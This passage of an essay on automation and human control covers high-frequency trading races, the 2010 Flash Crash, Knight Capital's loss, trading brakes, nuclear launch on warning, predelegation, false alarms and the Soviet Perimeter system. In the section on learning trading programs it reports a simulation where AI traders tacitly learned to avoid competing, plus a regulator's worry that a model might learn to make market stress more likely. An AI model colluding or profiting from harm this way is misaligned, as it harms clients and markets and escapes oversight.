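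Firms therefore kept spending. One private project in 2010 was a $300 million fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New York (Romero, 2015, *The Need for (Trading) Speed*). It cut a message's round trip from about 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links were soon faster. Budish, quoted by Markets Media, calls this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms share £10 million a year from these races equally, and a faster line costs £3 million. If only one firm buys the line, it wins every race and keeps £7 million, while the other gets nothing. If both buy it, they are equally fast and keep £2 million each. Each firm does better by buying the line whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither had it.

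Algorithmic trading is the clearest case of competitive pressure among the devices discussed so far. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, so a firm that required a trader to approve each order would lose every race to automated competitors. Even nuclear commanders, who worry about having only minutes to decide, have time to speak to each other.

Ordinary market data record the winner's trade but not the losers' failed attempts, so they could not be used to count races. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) counted races using the messages that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, they had 2.2 billion messages, covering every share in the FTSE 350 index on 43 trading days in 2015. A large company's shares had about one race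 a minute. Races most often lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about a fifth of all trading. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses.

The average race was worth only about half the smallest possible price step. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races cost investors about 0.5 basis points, or £5 on a trade of £100,000. If exchanges eliminated them, the cost of executing a trade immediately would fall by 17 per cent. Races in the world's share markets are worth about $5 billion a year in total, if London in 2015 was fairly typical. These sums matter little to a pension fund, but they are large enough to force a handful of trading firms to automate completely.

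Budish and his co-authors propose that exchanges hold an auction every tenth of a second instead of trading continuously. Orders that arrived between auctions would count as simultaneous and compete on price. In the earlier example, the firm would usually be able to cancel its offer before the next auction, and rivals who wanted the share would have to outbid each other. Auctions would make the race less wasteful, but they would not bring back human judgement, because a tenth of a second is still too short for a person to intervene.

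### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the Dow fell almost 1,000 points, about 9 per cent, and regained most of the loss within half an hour. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC investigated jointly. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists their preliminary findings from May and their final findings from September.

The final report, "Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010", traced the crash to a mutual fund company that wanted to protect the shares it held against a further fall. Prices were already down that day because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 pm the company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no minimum price or time limit. The company had once taken more than five hours to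 sell the same number, partly by hand.

The designers of such a rule assume that high volume means there are plenty of buyers. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly and hold very little overnight, at first bought many of the contracts. A few minutes later they began to sell them, largely to each other. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:28 they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The selling program counted all of this as volume. A 9 per cent rule sells 900 contracts in a minute when 10,000 change hands, and 1,800 if traders pass contracts back and forth until the total reaches 20,000, even if there are no new buyers.

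At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, called stop logic, halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Stop logic is meant to prevent a chain reaction of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price has fallen to a certain level (IFM, 2011). When trading resumed, buyers had returned and the price began to rise, but the selling program kept running for several more minutes.

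The pause did not cover individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved too far, and some then withdrew from the market while staff checked whether the data were correct. That was sensible for each firm, but it left hardly any real offers. Some trades went through at placeholder prices that dealers had never expected anyone to accept, with shares in sound companies selling for a cent and others for $100,000.

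*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011) used records that identified every trader in the E-mini and concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse. A later version of the paper reports that these traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. So no program had to malfunction to make the crash worse. The programs' usual trading was harmful when combined with a very large seller that paid no attention to price.

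In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing, to make it look as if many people wanted to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. His orders may have added to the selling pressure that day, but economists generally doubt they were a main cause.

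The New York Stock Exchange had kept a larger role for people. When a share's price moved sharply, trading in it switched from automatic execution to a slower auction run by its human market maker. Beunza and Millo studied the exchange between 2003 and 2012, and their paper *Blended Automation* (2015) argues that preserving its network of people made it more resilient in the Flash Crash. But trading could continue on faster venues while the exchange slowed down, so investors got the full benefit only if their orders went to the exchange.

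### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how one missed step in a software update cost the firm more than $460 million.

The faulty code was called Power Peg. It split a customer's order into many smaller ones and counted the shares traded, so that it would stop when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counting function elsewhere and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading scheme with code that was supposed to replace Power Peg and was switched on by the same signal. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and no one checked the work.

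The first warnings came at about 8:01 am on 1 August, when a Knight system began e-mailing staff the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not normally read them.

After the opening, orders with the reused signal reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without a working count of filled shares, it kept trading on orders that it had already filled. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was only for staff to check, and exceeding it did not block any orders. Technicians searched for the fault while the system was still connected to the market, and they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which started Power Peg on those too.

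In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 companies. It bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of others it did not own. Investors had to rescue it within days, and it merged with a competitor the next year.

Knight's managers had the authority to disconnect the system and several clues that something was wrong. They lacked a procedure for deciding when to disconnect it and tools for quickly tracing where the trades were coming from. Nine months earlier, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million after it accidentally traded on test data, and it fixed that problem without looking for similar ones. The SEC required brokers to have automatic limits that would stop orders once a firm exceeded its capital threshold, but Knight had none that covered the whole firm. It paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first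 enforcement action under this rule.

### Automatic brakes

After each failure, regulators and exchanges added ways to stop or slow trading. A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move beyond a set limit. A kill switch cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones. The next table shows the main American arrangements.

| Brake | What sets it off | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
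| Market-wide circuit breaker | S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent in a day | Exchange systems |
| Price band | A large company's share would trade over 5 per cent from its recent average | Exchange systems |
| Pre-trade limit | An order, or a firm's total exposure, is too large | The broker's system |
| Kill switch | A person presses it, or losses pass a limit | Staff or a program |
| Cancelled trades | A price was far from normal | Exchange officials, within written limits |
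| Speed bump | Every incoming order | A fixed delay |

Most of these brakes are themselves automatic rules. Regulators had little choice, because a person approving each halt would act too late to prevent the damage. But a halt can give people time to make some decisions themselves. A five-second halt was enough for some traders in 2010, and a fifteen-minute one lets a fund manager call colleagues and decide whether the news justifies the price.

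The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms had called for circuit breakers that would cover shares, futures and options together, and the first ones started in October 1988. They halted trading when the Dow fell by a set number of points. By October 1997 the index had risen so much that a fall of 7 per cent was enough to close the market for the day, which few people thought necessary. Exchanges then switched to percentage triggers. The market-wide breaker did not operate in the Flash Crash, because from 2:30 pm only a fall of at least 20 per cent would halt trading, and the Dow fell by about 9 per cent.

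CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, urged regulators in its statement on the crash to require brief pauses and uniform price limits in every share market. CME had an obvious interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing of the recovery supports the praise. Schapiro (2010), then the SEC's chair, told senators that month that the agency was working with exchanges to pause trading in individual shares after large price moves. Price bands replaced that scheme from 2013.

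Automatic trading halts can also fail. On the morning of 24 August 2015, the new price bands caused nearly 1,300 halts, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders could not tell what a fund was worth while some of the shares it held were not trading, which discouraged them from buying and so correcting its price. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. It closed the market that day and again on 7 January, when trading lasted less than half an hour. Investors had apparently rushed to sell before the limit stopped them. Regulators suspended the rule that night. American circuit breakers, which have a wider gap between their limits, stopped trading four times in March 2020 without a similar rush to sell, although nobody knows how far prices would have fallen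 otherwise.

Exchanges at first used their own judgement to decide which trades to cancel. On the evening of the Flash Crash, they agreed to cancel trades made at least 60 per cent away from the price just before the crash. Someone who had sold at a 59 per cent loss got nothing back, and no one could have known the threshold beforehand. The SEC therefore approved fixed thresholds later that year, which turned a human override into another rule. When Knight wanted its trades undone in 2012, exchanges cancelled only those in the six companies whose prices had moved by 30 per cent or more.

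IEX, an American exchange since 2016, deliberately delays orders by 350 millionths of a second by passing them through 38 miles of coiled fibre. During that time the exchange can update prices that are supposed to follow the wider market, so fast traders cannot trade against outdated ones. The London Stock Exchange's Turquoise platform instead made timing unpredictable by holding auctions at random moments. But a slower design does not necessarily attract business. Taiwan's exchange used to match orders in auctions every few seconds, much as Budish and his co-authors recommend, and moved to continuous trading in March 2020.

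### Programs that learn to trade

Nearly every order now passes through some program on its way to an exchange, so the automatic share of trading is hard to measure exactly. Estimates usually attribute about half of trading volume in American shares to high-frequency firms alone. India's regulator, SEBI, found that in equity derivatives in the year to March 2024, algorithmic trading produced 96 per cent of the profits of firms trading with their own money and 97 per cent of foreign investors' profits.

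Old-fashioned rules can still cause the largest accidents. On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, and cryptocurrency prices dropped. Crypto exchanges automatically sell a borrower's holdings when those holdings no longer cover the loan. In about a day the exchanges closed a record of more than $19 billion in positions, which drove prices down further. As with portfolio insurance, the rule triggered more selling as prices fell, and no circuit breaker covered all the exchanges.

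Newer systems learn a strategy from data or choose trades by reasoning about the market. In late 2025 the company Nof1 gave six general-purpose language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives by themselves. Four lost money in just over two weeks, and one lost more than 60 per cent. Those models were far weaker than today's, and results over such a short period mostly reflect luck. But the contest did show how easily anyone can hand a trading account to an AI agent.

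A more serious concern is that many learning systems trading together might compete less. In a 2025 paper, the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji reported on a simulated market in which programs learned to trade by trial and error. The programs came to avoid competing hard with each other and made higher profits as a result, although no one had told them to and they could not communicate. Competition law mostly depends on finding an agreement, and the programs had made none. Real markets have more participants and change faster than the simulation, so it is uncertain how often this would happen in them.

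In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar models might all sell at once, as the pension funds did in 1987. It added that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. American policy has moved towards fewer restrictions. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposed rule on brokers and advisers who use predictive technology in ways that put their own interests ahead of their clients'.

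India has gone further in regulating who may automate. Under rules that SEBI, its securities regulator, issued in February 2025 and applied to all brokers from April 2026, small investors can use algorithms only through a broker who is responsible for those algorithms. Each algorithm needs the exchange's approval and an identifying tag on its orders, so that the exchange can shut off one program without stopping the rest. Sellers of algorithms whose logic customers cannot see must register with SEBI and keep a research report on each one. This requirement is reasonable for a fixed formula but harder to meet for a system that changes its strategy as it learns.

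## Launch on warning and nuclear authority given in advance

A president facing a nuclear attack would have minutes to respond, which is long enough for a telephone call but not for much discussion, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. American presidents have dealt with this shortage of time in two ways. One is predelegation, in which they authorized commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. The other is launch on warning, in which a country fires its missiles on sensor evidence of an attack, before the attacking warheads land.

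### The minutes between launch and impact

A missile fired from the other side of the world reaches the United States in about 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine closer to the coast takes about 15, according to Bruce Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018). Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of the system he had worked in, describes what would happen in that time.

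Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines within about a minute. Warning crews have three minutes from the first reports to judge whether North America is under attack. If the threat looks real, officers connect the president to a conference call, where the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, may have only 30 seconds to explain the options. The president chooses one and proves his identity with a code. The Pentagon takes a couple of minutes to send the order, and the crews of the land-based missiles need little more than a minute to carry it out. The missiles must also get clear of the incoming explosions. According to a 1975 study cited by the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that gets secret documents declassified, they would reach a high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

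The next table combines these figures for a case in which everyone joins the call at once and the president waits for radar to confirm the satellite reports, which happens about halfway through the flight for land-based missiles.

| Step | Land-based attack (minute) | Submarine attack (minute) | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles take off | 0 | 0 | The attacker |
| Satellites detect them | 1 | 1 | Sensors and computers |
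| First judgement on the warning | 4 | 4 | Officers with checklists |
| Radar confirms the attack | 15 | 4 | Sensors and computers |
| Shortest briefing ends | 15.5 | 4.5 | Head of Strategic Command |
| Last moment to order a launch | 23 | 8 | The president |
| Warheads arrive | 30 | 15 | |

The president therefore has about seven and a half minutes in one case and three and a half in the other. Blair's own estimate is six minutes or less, and the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis's is two or three at best. The estimates differ mainly because nobody knows how long it would take to gather the advisers and rule out a false alarm. In October 1979 a warning system falsely reported a submarine missile off the coast of Oregon, and an officer telephoned William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning. The report made Odom "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes",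 according to his note quoted in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

Only the warning crews and the president have a real decision to make. The defence secretary can advise, but the order does not need the secretary's confirmation. Launch crews check the codes and, if they match, assume that the order came from the president. Blair reports that in exercises and in real incidents involving North Korean missiles, the call often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes none of them joined.

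The president may have less choice than it appears. General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, said that in practice the procedures pushed a president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Officers call this "jamming" the president. A president can always decline to launch and wait for more information, as Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) point out in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress requested. But declining takes unusual confidence when the president has four minutes and everyone on the line expects a yes.

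### Eisenhower's instructions

Launch on warning requires a living president to give the order. By the mid-1950s, a surprise attack on Washington could have killed everyone entitled to order retaliation, so President Dwight Eisenhower decided to give some of the orders in advance.

According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), Eisenhower allowed air defence forces in 1956 to use nuclear weapons against attacking bombers. In May 1957 he approved a broader authorization, which officials spent more than two years turning into detailed instructions. In late 1959 the instructions went to the heads of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers and missiles, and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic.

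In 1964, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy wrote a summary explaining what the commanders could do. The National Security Archive later obtained it.

| Situation | What a senior commander could do |
|---|---|
| Bombers are approaching the United States, or a submarine is about to fire on it | Use nuclear weapons against them in the upper air or at sea, without asking the president |
| Soviet strategic forces have attacked the United States and nobody can reach the president | The head of the Strategic Air Command orders an attack on the Soviet Union |
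| Soviet forces have attacked American forces abroad, and the president is out of reach or there is no time | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not against Soviet territory |

In the last two situations the commander first had to "make every effort" to consult the president, as long as this did not endanger his command. His authority also ended as soon as he could reach the president or a successor.

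Eisenhower worried about how commanders would read the instructions giving them advance authority to use nuclear weapons. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes a June 1958 meeting where he said that giving authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He had the wording tightened so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and he asked a senior defence official to meet the commanders and make sure they were of "one mind". Only six or seven commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to no one else.

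The wording still did not clearly distinguish nuclear attacks on American forces abroad from conventional ones, so if Soviet tanks had overrun those forces in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons. Burr thinks Eisenhower tolerated the risk because he did not expect Soviet leaders to choose their own destruction.

Bundy warned President Kennedy in January 1961 that a subordinate commander facing a Russian attack could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left Eisenhower's instructions unchanged, and they were in force during the Berlin and Cuban crises. In January 1963 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide. But in March 1964 McNamara recommended updated instructions that were "basically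 the same" as Eisenhower's, and President Johnson approved them. During that year's election campaign, Johnson publicly denied that any such authority existed, and he did not correct himself when Bundy advised him to.

Fear of being unable to act at all explains predelegation better than a wish to make a threat believable, because the arrangement stayed secret until the early 1980s. A government that wanted to convince Moscow that killing the president would not prevent retaliation would have had good reason to publicize it. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that allies who learned of the arrangement might restrict the use of American weapons or even expel American forces.

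Predelegation resembles an automatic rule because the president fixes the condition in advance. But a general has to decide whether the condition has occurred, and he can hesitate, try another telephone line, or notice that a supposed attack makes no sense. A machine tests only the conditions its designers thought to measure. However, the general might also panic or stretch his authority. Eisenhower wanted commanders to use their judgement about the facts but not about the policy, and it's doubtful that anyone could separate the two in the middle of a nuclear attack.

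### The fear of losing the missiles

From the early 1960s the United States kept much of its nuclear force in underground silos, whose fixed locations an enemy could target. In 1959 the scientist Jerome Wiesner told Eisenhower that heat sensors might give enough warning to fire American missiles before Soviet missiles destroyed them. Other officials were uneasy because a missile, unlike a bomber, cannot turn back after a false alarm.

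McNamara seems to have hated the idea of launching on warning. When an Air Force general used it to argue for warning satellites, McNamara reportedly replied that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that required 10,000 missiles. With enough missiles, some would survive any attack. Stronger silos and hidden submarines also help missiles survive, so launch on warning was never the only way to preserve the ability to retaliate.

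Satellites that could detect missile launches came into service in the early 1970s, and Blair recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times between 1972 and 1974. In 1979 Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, supported a "launch under attack" option in the war plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had given "launch under attack" and "launch on warning" the same definition, though some writers use the first term for a stricter version that requires more evidence. Odom wanted the option cancelled, but his superiors kept it. He argued that warning systems were not good enough, that American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos, and that their explosions could destroy other American missiles arriving later.

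Brown valued the option as a deterrent. Suppose the United States has 1,000 missiles in silos and a surprise attack would destroy 900. If the attacker is sure the Americans will wait, it expects 100 missiles in return. If it thinks there is an even chance that they will launch before its warheads land, it expects 550 on average. A president can therefore strengthen deterrence by leaving the attacker in doubt, without ever deciding to launch on warning. In his directive on the subject, President Reagan accordingly declined to rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner" but wanted to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty". The United States still does not say whether it would launch on warning or wait, as Hays (2026) notes in *On the Precipice*.

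But a bluff of this kind requires real preparations. Crews must always be ready to launch within minutes, so there is a risk of a mistaken launch even under a president who privately intends to wait.

### The Soviet version

The Soviet Union mostly planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. Its early-warning system was weak in the 1970s, and geography gave it less time than the United States had. A warning could lead the General Staff to issue a preliminary command that enabled the forces to retaliate, but they would launch only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

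In the 1980s Soviet planners worked towards being able to launch missiles while an attack was under way. Even a well-coordinated strike could not hit every silo at once, so some missiles might still be launched after the first explosions. Engineers also strengthened some silo-based missiles against nuclear effects. Blair believed that Soviet and later Russian forces came to depend on launch on warning, while other specialists think that Soviet leaders would have waited for the first explosions. Few documents are available to settle the question. Soviet leaders also feared that an attack would kill them before they could give an order, which led to Perimeter, a partly automatic system for sending the order without them.

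### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, software for testing computers at NORAD, the US–Canadian warning headquarters, somehow put a simulated Soviet attack on the live display. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard.

The two other command centres also received data directly from satellites and radars. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded a report in which Brown told Carter that officers there had noticed contradictions within a minute. For example, NORAD's screens showed over 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars that should have seen them were working normally and detected nothing. Brown wrote that the officers had conclusively rejected the warning in under six minutes. A later National Security Archive publication gives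 a less reassuring account, in which NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning that an "attack was underway". Brown was defending his own department, so there is reason for some caution about his version. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that relations with Moscow were calm enough to make people sceptical from the start.

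The alarms of June 1980 came from a faulty computer chip that cost less than 50 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other centres test messages with a field for the number of incoming missiles, which was normally zero. The chip sometimes replaced a zero with a 2. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs what followed in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023).

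At 2:25 am on 3 June, screens at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later they showed 200. Two minutes after the first reading, the duty officer sent bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, and the crews soon shut the engines down. Then the screens showed 2,020 land-based missiles. At the Pentagon, a display listed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. By about 2:40 every command post apparently believed the data were false, but at 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer raised the alert to a higher level, and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific. The command posts' conference ended at 2:57.

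Three days later the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. The Strategic Air Command again ordered crews to start their engines. It took 17 minutes to end its alert, although the conference had dismissed the warning after four. Podvig finds no reasonable explanation for either delay. The officers could see from the sensors that nothing was happening, but their checklists did not cover a display they did not trust.

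One of these alarms nearly reached Carter. Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to tell him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date is more likely, since that alarm came in the middle of the night and Odom later wrote that he had listened to the conference.

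On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites registered reflected sunlight as five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He had learned that a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and he distrusted the new satellites. Physics Today notes that ground radar, which would have detected real missiles a few minutes after the satellites did, showed nothing unusual.

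Popular accounts such as NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* probably overstate Petrov's part when they suggest that he may have prevented a nuclear war. The computer had already sent the alarm up the chain of command, at least three higher levels would have assessed it, and Soviet practice was to wait for explosions before retaliating. But nobody knows what those higher levels would have done if he had confirmed the attack, and Petrov did not know at the time.

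On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights, and Russian radar crews thought it resembled a missile from a submarine. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the message had not reached the crews. Barrett explains in *False Alarms, True Dangers* that a single rocket caused such concern because one warhead exploding high above Russia could disable electronics before a larger attack. The rocket was soon clearly heading away from Russia. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, though some specialists doubt that the danger was as great as this suggests.

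### Good checks or good luck

After the 1980 alarms, Brown told Carter in a memo that Time later quoted that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer data. The record consists of five alarms, counting the two in June separately, which is too few to support that claim. If each alarm had carried a one in ten chance of ending in a launch, there would still have been about a 59 per cent chance of no launch.

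How far each alarm went up the chain of command is better evidence. According to Blair, no American alarm reached the president during the Cold War, so several people could still have stopped each one. The people who doubted the warnings also had good reasons, above all a second, independent source of information. This is why the United States checks that two kinds of sensor, such as radar and heat-detecting satellites, agree before it concludes that an attack is happening. The rule would not have helped much in 1995, when the radar had correctly detected an object in flight.

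The political scientist Scott Sagan objects that the same errors could have ended differently at a tense moment, and rough arithmetic supports him. If serious false alarms happen twice a year and the chance of a surprise attack in a calm year is one in a thousand, then a thousand calm years would bring about 2,000 false alarms and one real attack. An officer who dismisses a warning in such a year is almost certainly right. But if the chance of an attack within the week rises to one in twenty during a grave crisis, it exceeds the chance of a false alarm that week, which is about one in 26. The same warning is then more likely to be real than false. Scepticism worked in 1979 partly because the news gave little reason to expect an attack, and it might not have been justified in October 1962.

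Human checks worked in these cases, but in fairly easy conditions. In June 1980, officers also continued with a procedure after they had stopped believing in the reason for it. Blair adds that presidents now hear about ambiguous warnings more often than they did in the Cold War, because more countries test missiles and their launches are harder to interpret.

### What leaders took back

Electronic locks partly reversed predelegation, because crews cannot fire a locked weapon until they receive a code from higher command. The United States fitted locks to its bomber weapons in 1970, its silo missiles in 1977 and its submarine missiles in 1997. But military command centres, not the president, hold the codes, so the locks restrain crews more than generals. Blair writes that presidents up to Reagan predelegated authority extensively and that the government cut this back at the end of the Cold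 War. The current instructions on predelegation are secret.

In September 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, so crews would need 12 to 24 hours to load their nuclear weapons. The bombers were the only part of the nuclear force that could turn back after a mistaken launch. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other, and American missiles now normally point at the open ocean. Blair compares re-aiming them at their old targets to changing television channels.

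About 400 American land-based missiles can still leave their silos within five minutes of an order. George W. Bush said as a candidate that keeping so many weapons on high alert created "unacceptable risks", and Barack Obama told the Pentagon to rely less on prompt launch, but neither took the missiles off alert. In 2019, Chambers and colleagues advised keeping the option of prompt launch because giving it up would reassure an attacker and might leave a president worse off in an extreme case. Blair wanted to abolish both prompt launch and the silo missiles, since submarines can wait for months.

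The submarines are a strong argument against rushing to launch the silo missiles before they are destroyed. They are a weaker answer to the fear that an attack would kill the president or cut communications, leaving nobody to give the submarines orders. Blair agrees with Chambers and colleagues that the remedy for that is to make the command system harder to destroy.

China may be moving in the opposite direction. It long kept a small force and planned to retaliate after an attack. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that China was shifting its policy "toward a launch-on-warning or early-warning counterstrike posture" and had probably loaded more than 100 new silos with missiles (*FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, 2026). Gebara was asking Congress for money, which gave him a reason to stress the threat. But the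 shift is plausible, because a country that builds silos comes to fear losing them, as American planners did in the 1960s.

### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls this a valuable first step and describes progress among nuclear states as modest. The agreement has no means of verification, and one would be hard to design because an inspector cannot easily tell whether a person or a program makes a decision.

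The next month Biden signed the US defence act for fiscal 2025. Section 1638 states that artificial intelligence "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes this as a policy statement. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, a campaign group that helped to write the section, says it "ensures" that AI will strengthen human decisions, but the section's "should" is weaker than that. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by banning spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it expired without becoming law.

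Encode notes that the section leaves room for AI in early warning. The Pentagon's 2022 policy is broader and keeps a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president as well as for carrying out his orders. That matters because every false alarm described here began with the information people received. In June 1980 there were humans in the loop at all four command centres, and Podvig asks what those officers would have done if they had received a polished assessment from an AI system instead of random numbers. They could have telephoned NORAD, but that would not have helped much if nobody there understood how the system had reached its conclusion.

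## The Soviet Perimeter system, or Dead Hand

Launch on warning requires leaders who can still give the order, so in the 1970s Soviet planners worked on Perimeter, a system for getting a launch order to the missiles if the leaders were dead or cut off. People often call it the Dead Hand (*Mertvaya Ruka*), though some of those involved used that name only for a fully automatic trigger, which the Soviet Union designed but probably never put into service.

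### Killing the people who give the order

Military planners call an attack on an enemy's leaders and their communications "decapitation." Blair (2014) argues that neither superpower could risk waiting out a nuclear attack during the Cold War, because the first warheads could easily kill its leaders or cut them off from their weapons.

The best evidence on Soviet fears comes from interviews that John Hines, an American defence analyst, held with former Soviet officials around the end of the Cold War. His doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), includes estimates of how much of its arsenal the country could still have fired after a full-scale attack. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had led the rocket forces' science committee, estimated 2 per cent of the missiles, and the rocket forces' research institute estimated 10 per cent. General Andrian Danilevich, a strategist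 on the General Staff, said that planners considered a tenth of the arsenal enough to do unacceptable damage. Retaliation would have just reached that threshold by the institute's estimate and fallen short by Kalashnikov's. Kalashnikov partly blamed poor communications. For example, only one military cable connected Moscow with the Far East.

Soviet safeguards against unauthorized launches made the country's missiles more vulnerable to an attack on its leadership. In the early 1970s the General Staff set out to gain absolute control over nuclear weapons. Danilevich recalled that planners then faced "the opposite question" of how to guarantee a launch. If the missiles could not fire without a code from Moscow, an enemy could prevent a launch by destroying Moscow before the code was sent.

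American policy added to the worry. President Carter's 1980 directive on nuclear targeting put more emphasis on striking Soviet leaders and command posts, and his officials leaked the gist so that Moscow would know. From late 1983 the United States stationed accurate Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on strategic weapons, thought the missiles' only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.

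Soviet leaders also seem to have dreaded the decision. Danilevich watched a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev had to press a button for a practice launch. Brezhnev was pale, his hand trembled, and he repeatedly asked his defence minister whether this was "definitely an exercise". Igor Illarionov, a defence official, said that neither Brezhnev nor his predecessor Nikita Khrushchev wanted personal responsibility for a launch, and that a meeting of all top officials would have taken hours. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who helped to build Perimeter, saw relief from personal responsibility as one of its merits. "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," he says in Nicholas Thompson's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). This motive is not quite blame avoidance, because few people would have survived to blame them.

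### From the war room to the missiles

Perimeter is normally off. In a crisis, the high command activates it by sending a coded message to a radio bunker. In the New York Times article *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) calls this the "fail deadly" message. Losing contact with headquarters prevents a launch in a fail-safe system, but helps cause one in Perimeter. The message contains part of the code that unlocks the missiles, so the bunker can then act without Moscow.

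Equipment then checks for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, using sensors for light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure. It also checks whether the bunker can still communicate with the General Staff. If it can, and 15 minutes to an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, according to Thompson. If there have been explosions and the bunker cannot reach the General Staff, authority to launch passes to the officers on duty in the bunker.

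If they use it, a buried antenna sends the order to command rockets up to 600 miles away. These rockets carry radio transmitters instead of warheads, and their silos can withstand more than twice the blast pressure that Soviet officers quoted for ordinary missile silos. The rockets fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order and the codes. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference book on Russian forces, they can broadcast for 20 to 50 minutes, and missiles in silos can launch without action by their own crews.

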